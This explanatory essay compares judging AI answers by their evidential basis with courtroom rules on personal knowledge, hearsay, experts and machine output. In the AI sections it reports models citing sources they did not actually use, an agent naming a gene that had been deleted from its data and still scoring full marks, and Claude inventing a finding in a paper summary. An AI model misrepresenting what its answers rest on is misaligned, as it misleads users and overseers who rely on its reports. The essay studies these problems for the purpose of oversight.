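# Judging AI answers by their evidential basis instead of their correctness

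## What does it mean to judge an answer by its basis?

The basis of an answer is what it actually came from, such as a document, a memory, another person's report, or a guess. Tests of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly ignore it and score correctness, meaning whether the answer matches the facts. Courts and philosophers consider basis as well. In court, the personal knowledge rule requires an ordinary witness to have perceived whatever the testimony describes. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. It is an open question whether the people and programs that check AI systems should also consider an answer's basis. The question matters in practice because they often have to judge an answer without knowing the right one.

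Suppose that somebody asks five AI systems when a certain bridge opened. All five answer "1931", which is true, but they arrive at the date in different ways:

- The reading system receives the archive record with the question and takes the date from it.
- The recalling system receives no document and produces the date from its training.
- The late-citing system receives the archive record, produces the date from its training anyway, and then cites the record.
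- The repeating system receives a web page that gives the date as 1931 and names no source.
- The guessing system receives nothing and picks a plausible year.

A correctness score compares each answer with the true date and gives all five full marks. That is enough for a person who only wants to know when this bridge opened, but it doesn't show how well each system will do on other bridges. If every bridge has fifty plausible opening years, the guessing system will get about two in a hundred right, and the repeating system will be as accurate as the web pages it receives. It would therefore take many questions to identify the guessing system by correctness alone.

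### Memory, context and citations

All these systems are language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes how knowledge from training comes to be stored in those weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the words "The capital of Hungary is" and will probably continue with "Budapest", without looking anything up. The knowledge a model can state without a document is called its parametric memory, because weights are also called parameters. Larger models recall more, and models in general recall a fact better if their training text mentioned it often.

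The other source is the context, the text that the model receives along with the question. Context matters because facts can change after training. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model that finished training before that match has only the old champions in its weights, so someone has to put the result into the context.

When a model's memory and its context disagree, it is hard to predict which the model will follow. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models prompts that stated something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. On average the models gave the memorised capital about 30 per cent of the time. Larger models tended to do so more often, but rewording the question could change a single model's rate by tens of percentage points. An overseer therefore cannot tell what an answer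 is based on just by knowing which model gave it. The answer itself often doesn't show this either, because in ordinary use memory and document usually agree, as they do about the bridge.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, puts a search step before the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word pieces. One network turned the question into a list of numbers and found the pieces whose lists matched it best. A second network received the question and the top few pieces, then wrote the answer. Many current chatbots and search tools use the same approach.

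A model that uses RAG can still draw on its parametric memory. On one set of test questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the passages, but the others probably came from memory or luck.

Many RAG systems also attach citations, markers that point from a statement to a passage. A reader naturally assumes that the cited passage both supports the statement and produced it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) separates these two claims. A passage can support a statement without having produced it. Some systems write the whole answer and only then search for passages that agree with it, so their citations cannot describe how the answer arose. Others write the answer and citations together, and their cited passages may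 or may not have produced the statements.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give a definition that covers both points. A citation is faithful if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and causally influenced it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have used the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then found a passage that agreed. The output is the same either way. They call the second case post-rationalisation, and in their experiment it accounted for up to 57 per cent of citations. The late-citing system's reference to the archive record is also post-rationalised.

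### What a support score can separate

An answer has support when the available evidence backs it, whatever produced the answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple test, which is to put "According to" and the source's name in front of the statement and check whether the resulting sentence is true.

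"According to the archive record, the bridge opened in 1931" is true, so the reading system and the late-citing system both pass. The recalling system and the guessing system fail because they received no text that could support their answers. The repeating system passes the bare test because the web page gives 1931, though a stricter checker might refuse to count a page that names no source. The score sorts the five answers into two or three groups, but it does not distinguish reading from late citing, or recalling from guessing.

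Even this depends on which evidence the checker counts. If the checker compares all five answers with the archive record, including answers from systems that never received the record, all five pass, because support depends on the answer and the evidence, not on which system gave the answer. As Worledge and colleagues point out, the same sources would corroborate an output if a different model had produced it.

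Models sometimes give correct answers without sufficient evidence for them, and an accuracy figure does not show when this happens. *EviDial* (2026) compared three language models on 87 predictions about depression. All three gave the correct label in the same 42 cases, but only 8 of these had sufficient evidence for that label. In 28 the evidence was partial or absent, and in 6 it was sufficient but pointed to the opposite label. Much of the problem lay in the material itself, since the evidence fell short in about 83 per cent of all the cases.

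Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, deliberately created the same situation. A model received a small table of candidates with one relevant entry missing. It was told that a missing entry meant "unknown" and that it could look the entry up. Each table had two hidden versions of the facts. The model received exactly the same text in both, but a definite answer given without looking was right in one version and wrong in the other. In one experiment with 64 such cases, the model made 21 of these unsupported claims, of which 11 were right and 10 were wrong. Scoring by correctness would reward the 11 and penalise the 10, although the only difference between them was luck.

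### What a basis score has to find out

To tell the reading system from the late-citing one, a scorer has to find out how each answer arose. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) contrasts the questions "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" Anyone who has the answer and the source can try to answer the first question. Even a complete record of one run is not enough to answer the second.

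Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove this for AI agents that analyse data. For any single run, including all its steps and its final answer, one can always describe two agents that would both produce that run on the same data, but only one of which would change its answer if the data changed. An evaluator who has only the original run sees the same material from both agents and must give them the same score, even though only one agent's answer depends on the data.

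The remedy is to change the evidence and run the system again. An overseer could edit the archive record to read "1940" and repeat the question. The reading system would now answer "1940", while the late-citing system would still answer "1931". Abbas and colleagues use a test of this form to measure provenance, meaning an answer's basis treated as a measurable property. A model might use the record but reject an edit that looks implausible, and the test would then wrongly count it as answering from memory.

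Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene identifies a certain type of cell in a dataset, after deleting that gene from the dataset. The agent noted that the gene was missing but named it anyway, as "the only option left". The answer received full marks on the benchmark. Across 18 such questions, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models scored 95 per cent with the data and 83 per cent without it. When Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when they removed the evidence and followed the evidence when they reversed it, the score fell to 41 per cent.

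So far every answer about the bridge has been true. A sixth system is misled. It carefully reads an archive record in which a clerk has swapped two digits, and so gives the false answer "1913".

| System | What produced the answer | Answer | Correct? | Backed by the text it received? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Archive record | 1931 | Yes | Yes |
| Recalling | Parametric memory | 1931 | Yes | It received none |
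| Late-citing | Parametric memory | 1931 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating | Unsourced web page | 1931 | Yes | Only by the unsourced page |
| Guessing | A guess | 1931 | Yes | It received none |
| Misled | Mistaken archive record | 1913 | No | Yes |

The misled system did the same thing as the reading system but got a false answer, while the guessing system got a true answer with no basis. Someone who only wants the date of this bridge should prefer the guess. But if most archive records are accurate, the misled system is the better choice for dating the next hundred bridges. Much of the disagreement over basis depends on whether the score is meant to judge a single answer or to help choose a system.

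Knowing an answer's basis also does not show how good that basis is. A large model's memory of a famous bridge may well be more reliable than an anonymous web page, even though anyone can open the page but not the memory. A scorer also needs to judge which sources to trust on which subjects.

### Who has to judge, and what they have to go on

An overseer is the person or program that scores, approves or rejects an AI system's answers. In training, the overseer supplies the reward that shapes the model. The reward can come from an answer key or from a second model that judges the answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared the two on mathematics problems. On one test, a model's score rose from 72.2 per cent to 76.9 per cent with rewards from a key, and to 76.8 per cent with rewards from a judge that had no reference answers. On two other sets of problems, neither was consistently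 better. In testing, the overseer is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a key. In use, it is often a single person deciding whether to accept a model's answer.

A person asking a question seldom has an answer key. People ask when a bridge opened because they do not know. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper. Claude wrote that poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent, but the paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change and did not look at memory. Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper.

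Questioning the model does not always make up for this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the situation to consultancy, an experiment in which a single adviser argues for an answer and a less capable judge asks questions. In earlier experiments with human participants, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

The same problem arises in training as models take on harder work. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work the overseer may be unable to verify. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that lie beyond any single expert, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires an oversight method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives an example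 similar to the bridge, in which a model learns to answer questions from a dataset as large as the web and the overseer wants to verify an answer while consulting only a small part of that dataset.

A support check can work without knowing the right answer. Bronder's checking program tried every permitted value for the missing entry, and if different values led to different correct answers, it flagged any definite answer as unsupported. It then had the entry looked up. All ten wrong answers changed to correct ones, and the eleven lucky answers stayed the same but now had evidence to support them. The tables were artificial, and few real questions have such a short list of possible facts. A check on the basis can also work without the right answer, but it requires either a second run with altered evidence or access to the inside of the model, and a person with one question about a bridge can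 rarely arrange either.

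## Why do courts exclude testimony that might be true?

A court, like the person with one question about a bridge, has no answer key. The judge or jury must work out what happened from what other people tell them. But a court can usually ask a witness how she knows. In the United States, a judge may then keep her statement from the jury because of her reply, without forming a view on whether the statement is true.

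A decision to exclude testimony is about admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider the evidence. Weight is how much the evidence counts once it is admitted. The judge decides admissibility and the jury decides weight, or the judge decides both if there is no jury. Lawyers have argued for two centuries about whether a poor basis for testimony should affect its admissibility or its weight.

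### The personal knowledge rule

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply to trials in US federal courts, and many states have similar rules. Under Rule 602, a witness may testify to something only if there is evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that she has personal knowledge of it. Her own testimony can be that evidence. The rule does not apply to expert testimony.

The witness must have perceived what she describes, but she may have perceived it wrongly. According to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, personal knowledge may consist of what a witness "thinks he knows from personal perception". Someone who watched a traffic light and mistook its colour therefore has personal knowledge, much as the misled system in the bridge example did read the archive record.

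A judge can reject testimony for lack of personal knowledge only if no reasonable juror could believe that the witness perceived the event, according to the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge* (2014), which explains that state's version of the rule. Suppose a judge thinks there is one chance in three that a witness on a dark street was facing the traffic light. The testimony still meets Rule 602 if a reasonable juror could believe that the witness was facing it. Federal appeals judges in *U.S. v. Hickey* (1990) called this threshold "low".

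In practice, a witness can usually satisfy the rule by saying "I was at the crossing and I saw it." A liar who was never there can say the same thing, and the judge will often allow the testimony. The rule makes witnesses claim a basis, which the other side's lawyer can then attack in cross-examination, but it does little to verify that basis.

A witness can also testify without being certain. The textbook *Understanding Evidence* explains in its *Key Points* that phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not positive" do not make testimony inadmissible if the witness had an opportunity to observe. The jury can give the testimony less weight.

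It can be hard to tell an unsure witness from one who has no basis for his testimony. In the Fourth Circuit's *M.B.A.F.B. Federal Credit Union v. Cumis Insurance Society, Inc* (1982), a credit union had lent John Stowe at least $200,000 against land he bought for $72,000 on the day of the loan. The credit union blamed its manager, Jack Montgomery, and claimed on its insurance. Stowe testified that he thought Montgomery knew the purchase price. He said he might have discussed it with Montgomery but could not recall doing so. On cross-examination, he agreed that he was assuming his lawyer had passed the price on. The lawyer testified that, as far as he could recall, he had told nobody at the credit union.

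Two of the three appeal judges upheld the decision to admit Stowe's testimony. They called the question close, but held that a witness's knowledge need not be certain and that the jury could decide how much weight to give the testimony. The third judge, Chapman, would have excluded it as speculation. His view fits Stowe's answers better. A hazy memory of a conversation is still a memory, but when asked to suppose that the lawyer had not told Montgomery, Stowe said he had no other reason to think Montgomery knew.

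The threshold in Rule 602 is an application of Rule 104(b), which covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. For example, a spoken warning shows that a man knew of a danger only if he heard it. Rule 104(a) governs most other questions about admissibility, and it requires the judge to find that the necessary facts are more likely than not true. The Supreme Court set that standard in 1987, but it is not in the rule's text.

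The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules, has proposed adding the standard to Rule 104(a). It also wants to remove the idea of "conditional" relevance from Rule 104(b), because almost all evidence is relevant only if other facts hold. The proposal would probably change little for personal knowledge, because Rule 602 has its own wording and the new Rule 104(a) would allow other rules to set a different standard. Berman (2026) also quotes a draft note in which the committee equates its new test for relevance with "sufficient to support a finding". The proposal is not yet law, and the public can comment on it until February 15, 2027 (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana, 2026).

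### Testifying to a fact and repeating a statement

Suppose a blue car hits a van at a junction and the van's driver sues. The main question at trial is whether the blue car ran a red light. Rosa was at home and saw nothing, but her neighbour Karl told her about the crash that evening.

If Rosa only heard that the car ran the light but testifies to it as fact, the judge should exclude her testimony under Rule 602 because she lacks personal knowledge, even if the car did run the light.

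If she testifies that "my neighbour said the car ran the light", the personal knowledge objection fails because she did hear her neighbour Karl say it, but the other side can now object that the testimony is hearsay. Rule 801 defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker did not make while testifying at the current trial and that a party offers as evidence that what it asserts is true. Under Rule 802, hearsay is inadmissible unless a federal statute or another rule provides otherwise.

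The same words can be admissible for a different purpose. If the dispute were about whether Karl could speak after the crash, Rosa could repeat what he said, because the truth of his words would not matter. The U.S. Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) describes a business example in its drafters' notes, in which a company offered customers' letters of complaint to explain why it had cancelled a dealer's franchise. The letters could show the company's reason even if the complaints were unfounded.

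Karl also needs a basis for his statement. The Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 602. Lack of Personal Knowledge* includes a 1977 comment that courts have generally required the person who made a hearsay statement to have first-hand knowledge, even when an exception would allow the statement. If Karl was only repeating what a passer-by told him, his statement is no better than Rosa's.

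The Massachusetts Court System's *Guide to Evidence Section 602. Need for personal knowledge* (2025) describes a 2016 firearms case in which the prosecution had to prove that a gun worked. The prosecution's only evidence was the owner's account of what a salesman had said, which the jury heard because the defence did not object. The gun may well have worked, but the appeals court reversed the conviction because nothing indicated that the salesman had personal knowledge.

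A witness can have a good basis for some statements and not for others. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Lamar* (2025), prosecutors accused Rollie Lamar of running a marijuana business supplied by a courier named Lewis, who died before the trial. Lewis's girlfriend, Anna Sizemore, testified about his trips to Detroit and his money. Lamar argued that this testimony was hearsay because she could have learned all of it only from Lewis.

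The appeals court examined Sizemore's statements separately. She and Lewis had shared their phone locations, and she often checked his while he was away. Her estimate that he went to Detroit at least twice a week for a year therefore came from her own observation. She also lived with Lewis, shared household expenses with him and had returned one of his rental cars, so the court accepted that she knew roughly how he earned and spent his money. But she might have known exactly how much he made from each trip only because he told her. The court called any remaining hearsay harmless and upheld the convictions.

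The court's reasoning is more convincing about the trips than about the money. Sizemore could see where Lewis's phone was, but the court did not explain how she could have observed for herself, rather than heard from Lewis, that his income came from Lamar.

### The hearsay dangers and the exceptions

Karl's statement could mislead a jury in four ways:

- **Misperception:** the sun was in his eyes and he mistook the colour of the light.
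- **Faulty memory:** he saw the light correctly but had confused the two vehicles by the evening.
- **Insincerity:** he lied to Rosa because the van's driver is his friend.
- **Ambiguity:** by "ran the light" he meant that the car crossed on yellow.

All four dangers also exist when Karl testifies in person. But then he takes an oath, the jury can watch him, and the other side's lawyer can ask where he was standing and what he meant. If Rosa repeats his words instead, the lawyer can ask her whether she heard him correctly, but she may know nothing about where he stood or what he saw.

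The rules make many exceptions for statements where one or more of these dangers seem smaller. The table applies some of the main exceptions to the collision.

| Exception | Example | Usual reason for trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| Present sense impression, Rule 803(1) | Karl says "That car just ran the light" as it happens | He has no time to forget and little time to invent |
| Excited utterance, Rule 803(2) | Karl screams the same words in shock | Shock makes a calculated lie less likely |
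| Medical statement, Rule 803(4) | The van's driver tells a doctor where it hurts | Patients want the right treatment |
| Business record, Rule 803(6) | A garage logs the damage to the van | Staff make such records routinely and at the time |
| Dying declaration, Rule 804(b)(2) | A passenger who expects to die describes the crash | People supposedly do not lie when they expect to die |
| Statement against interest, Rule 804(b)(3) | A passenger admits grabbing the wheel, then disappears | People seldom invent facts that could cost them dearly |

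Exceptions under Rule 803 apply even if the speaker could come to court, while those under Rule 804 apply only if the speaker is unavailable, for example because of death or serious illness. When one person reports what another reported, Rule 805 requires an exception for each step. Rule 806 lets the other side attack an absent speaker's credibility much as if the speaker had testified. Rule 807 lets a judge admit hearsay outside the listed exceptions if it is trustworthy enough and is better evidence on the point than anything else the party could reasonably obtain.

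Rule 803 also covers statements in authentic documents from before 1998. The archive record that gave 1931 as the bridge's opening date would probably qualify, although nobody could question the clerk who wrote it.

Some of the reasons in the table are weak. Shock may make lying harder, but it can also make people see and remember events less accurately. Many people who expect to die have friends to protect or enemies to blame, so they may still have a reason to lie.

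Reliability also doesn't explain every statement the hearsay rule allows. If the blue car's driver told a friend "I ran the light", the van's driver can use that statement at trial, because the rules do not count a party's own statement as hearsay when the other side offers it. The Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes attributes this to the adversary system, in which each side is responsible for its own words. It also does not require the party to have had first-hand knowledge of what they said.

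### Opinions and experts

Witnesses often go beyond what they perceived. Someone who watched the blue car approach may say that it was "going too fast to stop". Rule 701 allows an ordinary witness to give an opinion if it is rationally based on what she perceived, helps the jury, and does not depend on specialised knowledge.

Experts can rely on much more than personal knowledge. An engineer who was in another city on the day of the crash may tell the jury how fast the blue car was going, using a police officer's measurements of the skid marks.

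Rule 702 imposes different requirements on her. As the U.S. Courts' edition of the rules, with its *Historical Note*, sets out, the party calling her must show that it is more likely than not that:

- her specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- her testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

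This test is stricter than Rule 602's because the judge must actually be persuaded. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that the standard was added to the text of Rule 702 in 2023 because many courts had been treating these requirements as matters of weight rather than admissibility.

Rule 703 lets an expert rely on facts she learned from others, even inadmissible ones, if experts in her field would reasonably rely on that kind of information. The drafters gave the example of a physician, who makes life-and-death decisions using patients' accounts, nurses' reports and X-rays. It would be strange for a court to reject a diagnosis because the doctor based it on the same information she uses at work. Requiring first-hand perception would also rule out most expertise, since no engineer has repeated every experiment behind her formulas.

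A witness's testimony can therefore have an acceptable basis in either personal knowledge or expertise. Rosa could only pass on what Karl told her, whereas an engineer can judge whether the officer's measurements are plausible. The other side can cross-examine the engineer about that judgement, and under Rule 705 she may then have to disclose the facts underlying it.

A party could use an expert to get inadmissible hearsay in front of the jury. Rule 703 limits this by allowing the party that called the expert to disclose inadmissible facts behind the opinion to the jury only if their value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice.

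In criminal trials, the Constitution adds another limit. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses by telling the jury about a positive drug test that another analyst had reported. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, lower courts now disagree about whether an expert may rely on such a report without disclosing it, and most appear to think an expert may not. The committee has postponed any change to Rule 703.

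### Sources that nobody can question

The most common justification for excluding hearsay is that nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. The drafters of the federal rules emphasized this reason most, although they called the idea that cross-examination exposes mistakes a "belief, or perhaps hope".

Their caution was reasonable, at least about watching a witness's behaviour. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of many experiments in which people judged whether a speaker was lying. On average, people were right about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Jurors may therefore learn little from Karl's face, though they could still learn a great deal from his answers, for example if he admits that he was looking at his phone.

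This justification applies less directly to Rule 602. Rosa is in court, and one question would reveal that she did not see the crash. But once she admits that, her testimony is worth only as much as Karl's statement, which nobody can test by questioning her. Without Rule 602, a witness could avoid the hearsay rule by leaving out the words "my neighbour said".

The drafters also acknowledged that much good evidence comes from people whom nobody can question. They wrote that some of it may be "inherently superior" to testimony given in court. A garage's log from the day of the crash, for example, is probably better evidence of the damage than a mechanic's memory two years later. They added that it would be "clear folly" always to do without second-best evidence when there is nothing better. A court has good reason to make Karl testify if he is alive and lives next door, because he can then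 be cross-examined. If he is dead, the lack of cross-examination is a reason to treat his statement with caution, but excluding it may leave the court knowing nothing about the light.

A recent change to Rule 801 follows the same logic. Suppose Karl does testify that the light was green, and the other side points out that he told Rosa it was red. The jury could always use the earlier statement to doubt his testimony. But it could not treat the statement as proof that the light was red unless Karl had made it under penalty of perjury at an earlier proceeding or deposition. An amendment that the Supreme Court (2026) adopted in April removed this condition on 1 December 2026. Lawyers can question Karl about both versions in front of the jury, and the jury can now believe either. The change does not affect statements whose source can never testify, including the output of machines.

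### Getting the parties to bring better evidence

Dale Nance argued instead, in *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988), that many exclusionary rules make sense as incentives for the parties to bring the best evidence they reasonably can. On this view, the judge excludes Rosa's account so that the van's driver will call Karl. Karl's testimony would help even a perfectly rational jury, so the case for excluding Rosa's account doesn't depend on jurors giving it too much weight.

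This argument gives a reason to exclude evidence that has some value. If Rosa's version were always admissible, the van's driver might offer it instead of calling Karl, especially if Karl would probably do badly under cross-examination. The other side could call Karl itself, but his answers might hurt its case.

Several rules fit this account well. Rule 804 relaxes the hearsay ban when the speaker is unavailable, Rule 807 requires the evidence to be better than any reasonable alternative, and Rule 602 gives parties a reason to find someone who was at the junction. The exceptions in Rule 803 fit less well, because they apply even when the speaker could easily come to court. Some of them do so because the earlier statement is the better evidence, as with the garage's log, but this is less clear for a scream in the street.

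The incentive also disappears when no better evidence is available. If Karl has died and no exception applies, excluding his statement cannot produce a better witness. It can only encourage people to record evidence more carefully in future, which does not help the van's driver.

### How jurors weigh hearsay

Another traditional worry is that jurors give hearsay too much weight. Psychologists have tested this with mock jurors, who read or watch an invented trial and then give a verdict.

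Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos (1991) gave mock jurors written versions of a criminal case, independently varying the strength of the hearsay and of the other evidence. The other evidence affected the verdicts, but the hearsay had no significant effect. Peter Miene, Roger Park and Eugene Borgida (1992) showed participants a videotaped theft trial. The eyewitness's account was more persuasive to participants who heard it from the eyewitness than to those who heard it secondhand.

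Hearsay can matter more in other kinds of cases. Jonathan Golding and colleagues (1997) had people read summaries of a child sexual abuse trial. In one version, an adult testified about what the child had said, and in another, neither the child nor the adult testified. Readers found the adult quite believable and were more likely to think the defendant guilty when the adult testified.

These experiments are evidence that jurors don't treat all hearsay like eyewitness testimony, but they don't establish that jurors give it the right weight. If a second-hand account deserves a quarter of the weight of an eyewitness's and jurors give it half, they are discounting it but still overvaluing it. To detect this, an experimenter would need to know how accurate the second-hand account was, and an invented trial usually has no real events to check it against. Mock jurors also know that their verdict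 won't send anyone to prison.

The structure of the rules does not suggest much distrust of jurors either. Under Rule 602, jurors decide doubtful cases of personal knowledge. Berman quotes the 2026 draft note to Rule 104, in which the committee describes the jury as "in as good a position to determine relevance as is the court". The hearsay rule also applies in trials without a jury, where the judge has to hear the evidence to exclude it. Overvaluation may justify warning the jury or excluding particularly misleading statements, but the experiments provide little support for a general ban.

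### Fairness to the accused

In criminal trials, courts also exclude testimony for a reason that does not depend only on accuracy. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. If the state wants to imprison someone because of what Karl said, the defendant should be able to make Karl say it in court and answer questions about it.

In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the right to confront witnesses bars prosecutors from using an absent witness's "testimonial" statement, such as a formal statement to the police, unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine. This rule applies however reliable a judge thinks the statement is. Justice Scalia compared skipping confrontation because testimony is obviously reliable to skipping a jury trial because a defendant is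 obviously guilty.

This is probably the best reason for strict exclusion, but it does not apply when two drivers sue each other over a collision, or when the defendant wants to use hearsay. The drafters of the federal rules knew this. They kept a general hearsay rule partly because, without it, the law of evidence would split into separate systems for criminal and civil cases, which they considered undesirable.

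### Bentham's case for free proof

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked exclusionary rules in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He observed that people in ordinary life rely on what others tell them and become suspicious when they have a reason to. He thought courts should generally do the same, hearing all relevant evidence, with suitable instructions on how to treat it, and giving each piece the weight it deserves. This approach is now called free proof.

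Bentham considered hearsay inferior to direct testimony. He called it "makeshift" evidence because the other side could not cross-examine the original speaker. He would have excluded it if that person could reasonably come to court, but admitted it if bringing them was impossible or would cause too much delay, trouble or expense. He thought a mistake caused by missing information was worse than one caused by imperfect information, partly because a court could correct the second kind in a new trial once the flaw came to light.

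Bentham and Nance agree about Rosa's testimony if Karl lives next door, because both want the court to hear from Karl. Their arguments also lead to the same conclusion if Karl is dead. Bentham's real objection is to a rule that excludes a dead man's statement because it fits no listed exception.

American reformers came close to adopting Bentham's position. In 1942 the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed admitting hearsay whenever the speaker was unavailable. It argued that jurors assess hearsay in everyday life and can do so in court. Courts and legislatures did not take up the proposal at first. The drafters of the federal rules later rejected the same idea because they wanted some particular assurance that an absent speaker was credible.

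The drafters also rejected a more flexible scheme in which judges would weigh the value of each hearsay statement against its risks. They thought this would give judges too much discretion and make it harder for lawyers to predict rulings and prepare for trial. They also found it odd for a judge to exclude evidence because the judge did not believe it, since the jury normally decides what to believe. These serious practical objections are reasons to have clear rules, but they do not show that the rule should be to exclude hearsay.

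A more philosophical reply to Bentham uses epistemic contextualism, the view that how much justification a person needs to count as knowing something depends on the context. If Karl told Rosa that the blue car ran the light, she might reasonably say over dinner that she knows it did. In a criminal trial, the same basis would not be enough. The contextualist worries that hearsay brings everyday standards into the courtroom, because people normally assess hearsay by those standards. Two defendants facing the same charge might then be tried by different standards, depending on how much hearsay each jury heard. Excluding hearsay, even reliable hearsay, would keep the standard high and consistent.

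This explains why our everyday habit of trusting others might not transfer to a trial, a possibility Bentham's argument tends to leave out. But it depends on the claim that hearing hearsay lowers jurors' standard for the rest of the case. Judges already tell jurors how certain they must be before they convict, and it is not obvious why Rosa's testimony would undo that instruction. If it did, the existing exceptions would be a problem too, since they admit business records, screams in the street and engravings on urns. The mock-juror experiments also offer little support for the claim, because in two of them participants seemed to treat hearsay as weaker evidence.

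### England's move from exclusion to weight

England and Wales have largely adopted Bentham's approach in civil cases. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, which came into force in 1997, courts may not exclude evidence in these cases on the ground that it is hearsay, even if it is a report of a report. They can still exclude it on other grounds.

The Act also contains safeguards. A party that plans to use hearsay should normally give the other side notice. Without notice, the evidence is still admissible, but the judge may give it less weight or make the party pay costs. If Rosa repeats Karl's statement and nobody calls Karl, the other side can ask the court for permission to call and cross-examine him.

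Section 4 of the Act lists things that the judge may consider when weighing hearsay:

- whether the party could reasonably have brought the original speaker to court;
- whether the speaker made the statement at about the time of the events;
- whether the evidence passed through more than one person;
- whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent something;
- whether the statement was edited, or made with someone else or for a particular purpose; and
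- whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent a proper assessment of its weight.

Most of these questions correspond to a reason for the old rule. The first is about bringing the best evidence, the second about memory, and the fourth about sincerity. An English judge who hears Rosa's account would still want to know why Karl is absent and when he spoke to her, but unsatisfactory answers would reduce the weight of the evidence instead of keeping it out.

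The change was easier in civil cases because judges usually decide them without a jury, so there is less reason to worry about how jurors will treat hearsay. Judges also normally have to give reasons for their decisions, so the losing side can see how much weight a statement received and may be able to appeal. English criminal courts still restrict hearsay, but they can admit it if, for example, a witness has died or is too frightened to testify, or if the court considers it to be in the interests of justice.

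## How do courts treat statements produced by machines?

Suppose Karl was indoors and nobody saw the blue car reach the junction, but a red-light camera recorded it and its software printed the report "Vehicle entered 1.3 seconds after red." If Karl had written those words and then stayed away from the trial, the other side could probably have kept them out as hearsay. Although the camera can't be cross-examined either, an American court will usually let the jury see its report.

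### Why machine output usually escapes the hearsay rule

Under Rule 801, only a person's assertion can be a hearsay "statement", so the hearsay ban does not cover a camera's output. The personal knowledge rule doesn't exclude that output either, because it applies only to witnesses.

In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to a map. Prosecutors had charged Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado with illegally re-entering the United States after officers arrested him near the Mexican border. He said he had been on the Mexican side, waiting for instructions from a smuggler. One officer testified that she had read their position from a GPS device and typed the coordinates into Google Earth, which put a labelled "tack" on the map north of the border. The court accepted that the tack would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand, but treated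 it more like a physical object because the program had placed it. *Machine Testimony* (2017), by the law professor Andrea Roth, begins with this case.

The court acknowledged that machines can be wrong, but left their errors to two other rules, judicial notice and authentication. Judicial notice lets a judge accept a fact as too well established to need proof. Authentication, under Rule 901, requires a party to show that an item is what the party says it is. A party can authenticate the output of a process with evidence that the process gives accurate results. But Rule 901 sets the same low threshold as the personal knowledge rule, so a judge who doubts a program may still have to accept its output as authentic if a reasonable juror could find it authentic.

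The hearsay rule still covers human statements that a machine stores or passes on. If Karl sends Rosa a text message about the crash, the message is Karl's statement, even though her phone displays it. Courts have not always distinguished human statements from machine output in the same way. Roth cites a 2008 case in which Delaware's highest court excluded Mapquest's driving estimates as hearsay.

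The distinction between a machine's output and a person's statement matters a good deal in criminal trials. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), an expert used printouts from tests run by other people to tell the jury about alcohol and the drug PCP in a driver's blood. The Fourth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that the raw data came from the machines and not the technicians, so neither the hearsay rule nor the right to confront witnesses kept it out. In *Smith v. Arizona*, by contrast, the jury heard an absent analyst's written conclusions, which are a person's statements. A defendant may therefore find the same result harder to challenge when a machine prints it than when an analyst writes it down.

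### Conduits, tools and sources

Roth thinks courts should ask whether the jury has to trust the machine for the evidence to prove anything. The jury doesn't have to when the machine is a conduit, as Rosa's phone is for Karl's claim, or a tool, like a centrifuge that separates a blood sample. Instead, it has to trust Karl or the analyst who used the centrifuge. Machine output can also be used for something other than proving that it is true, as when a driver mentions a satnav's instruction to explain why he braked.

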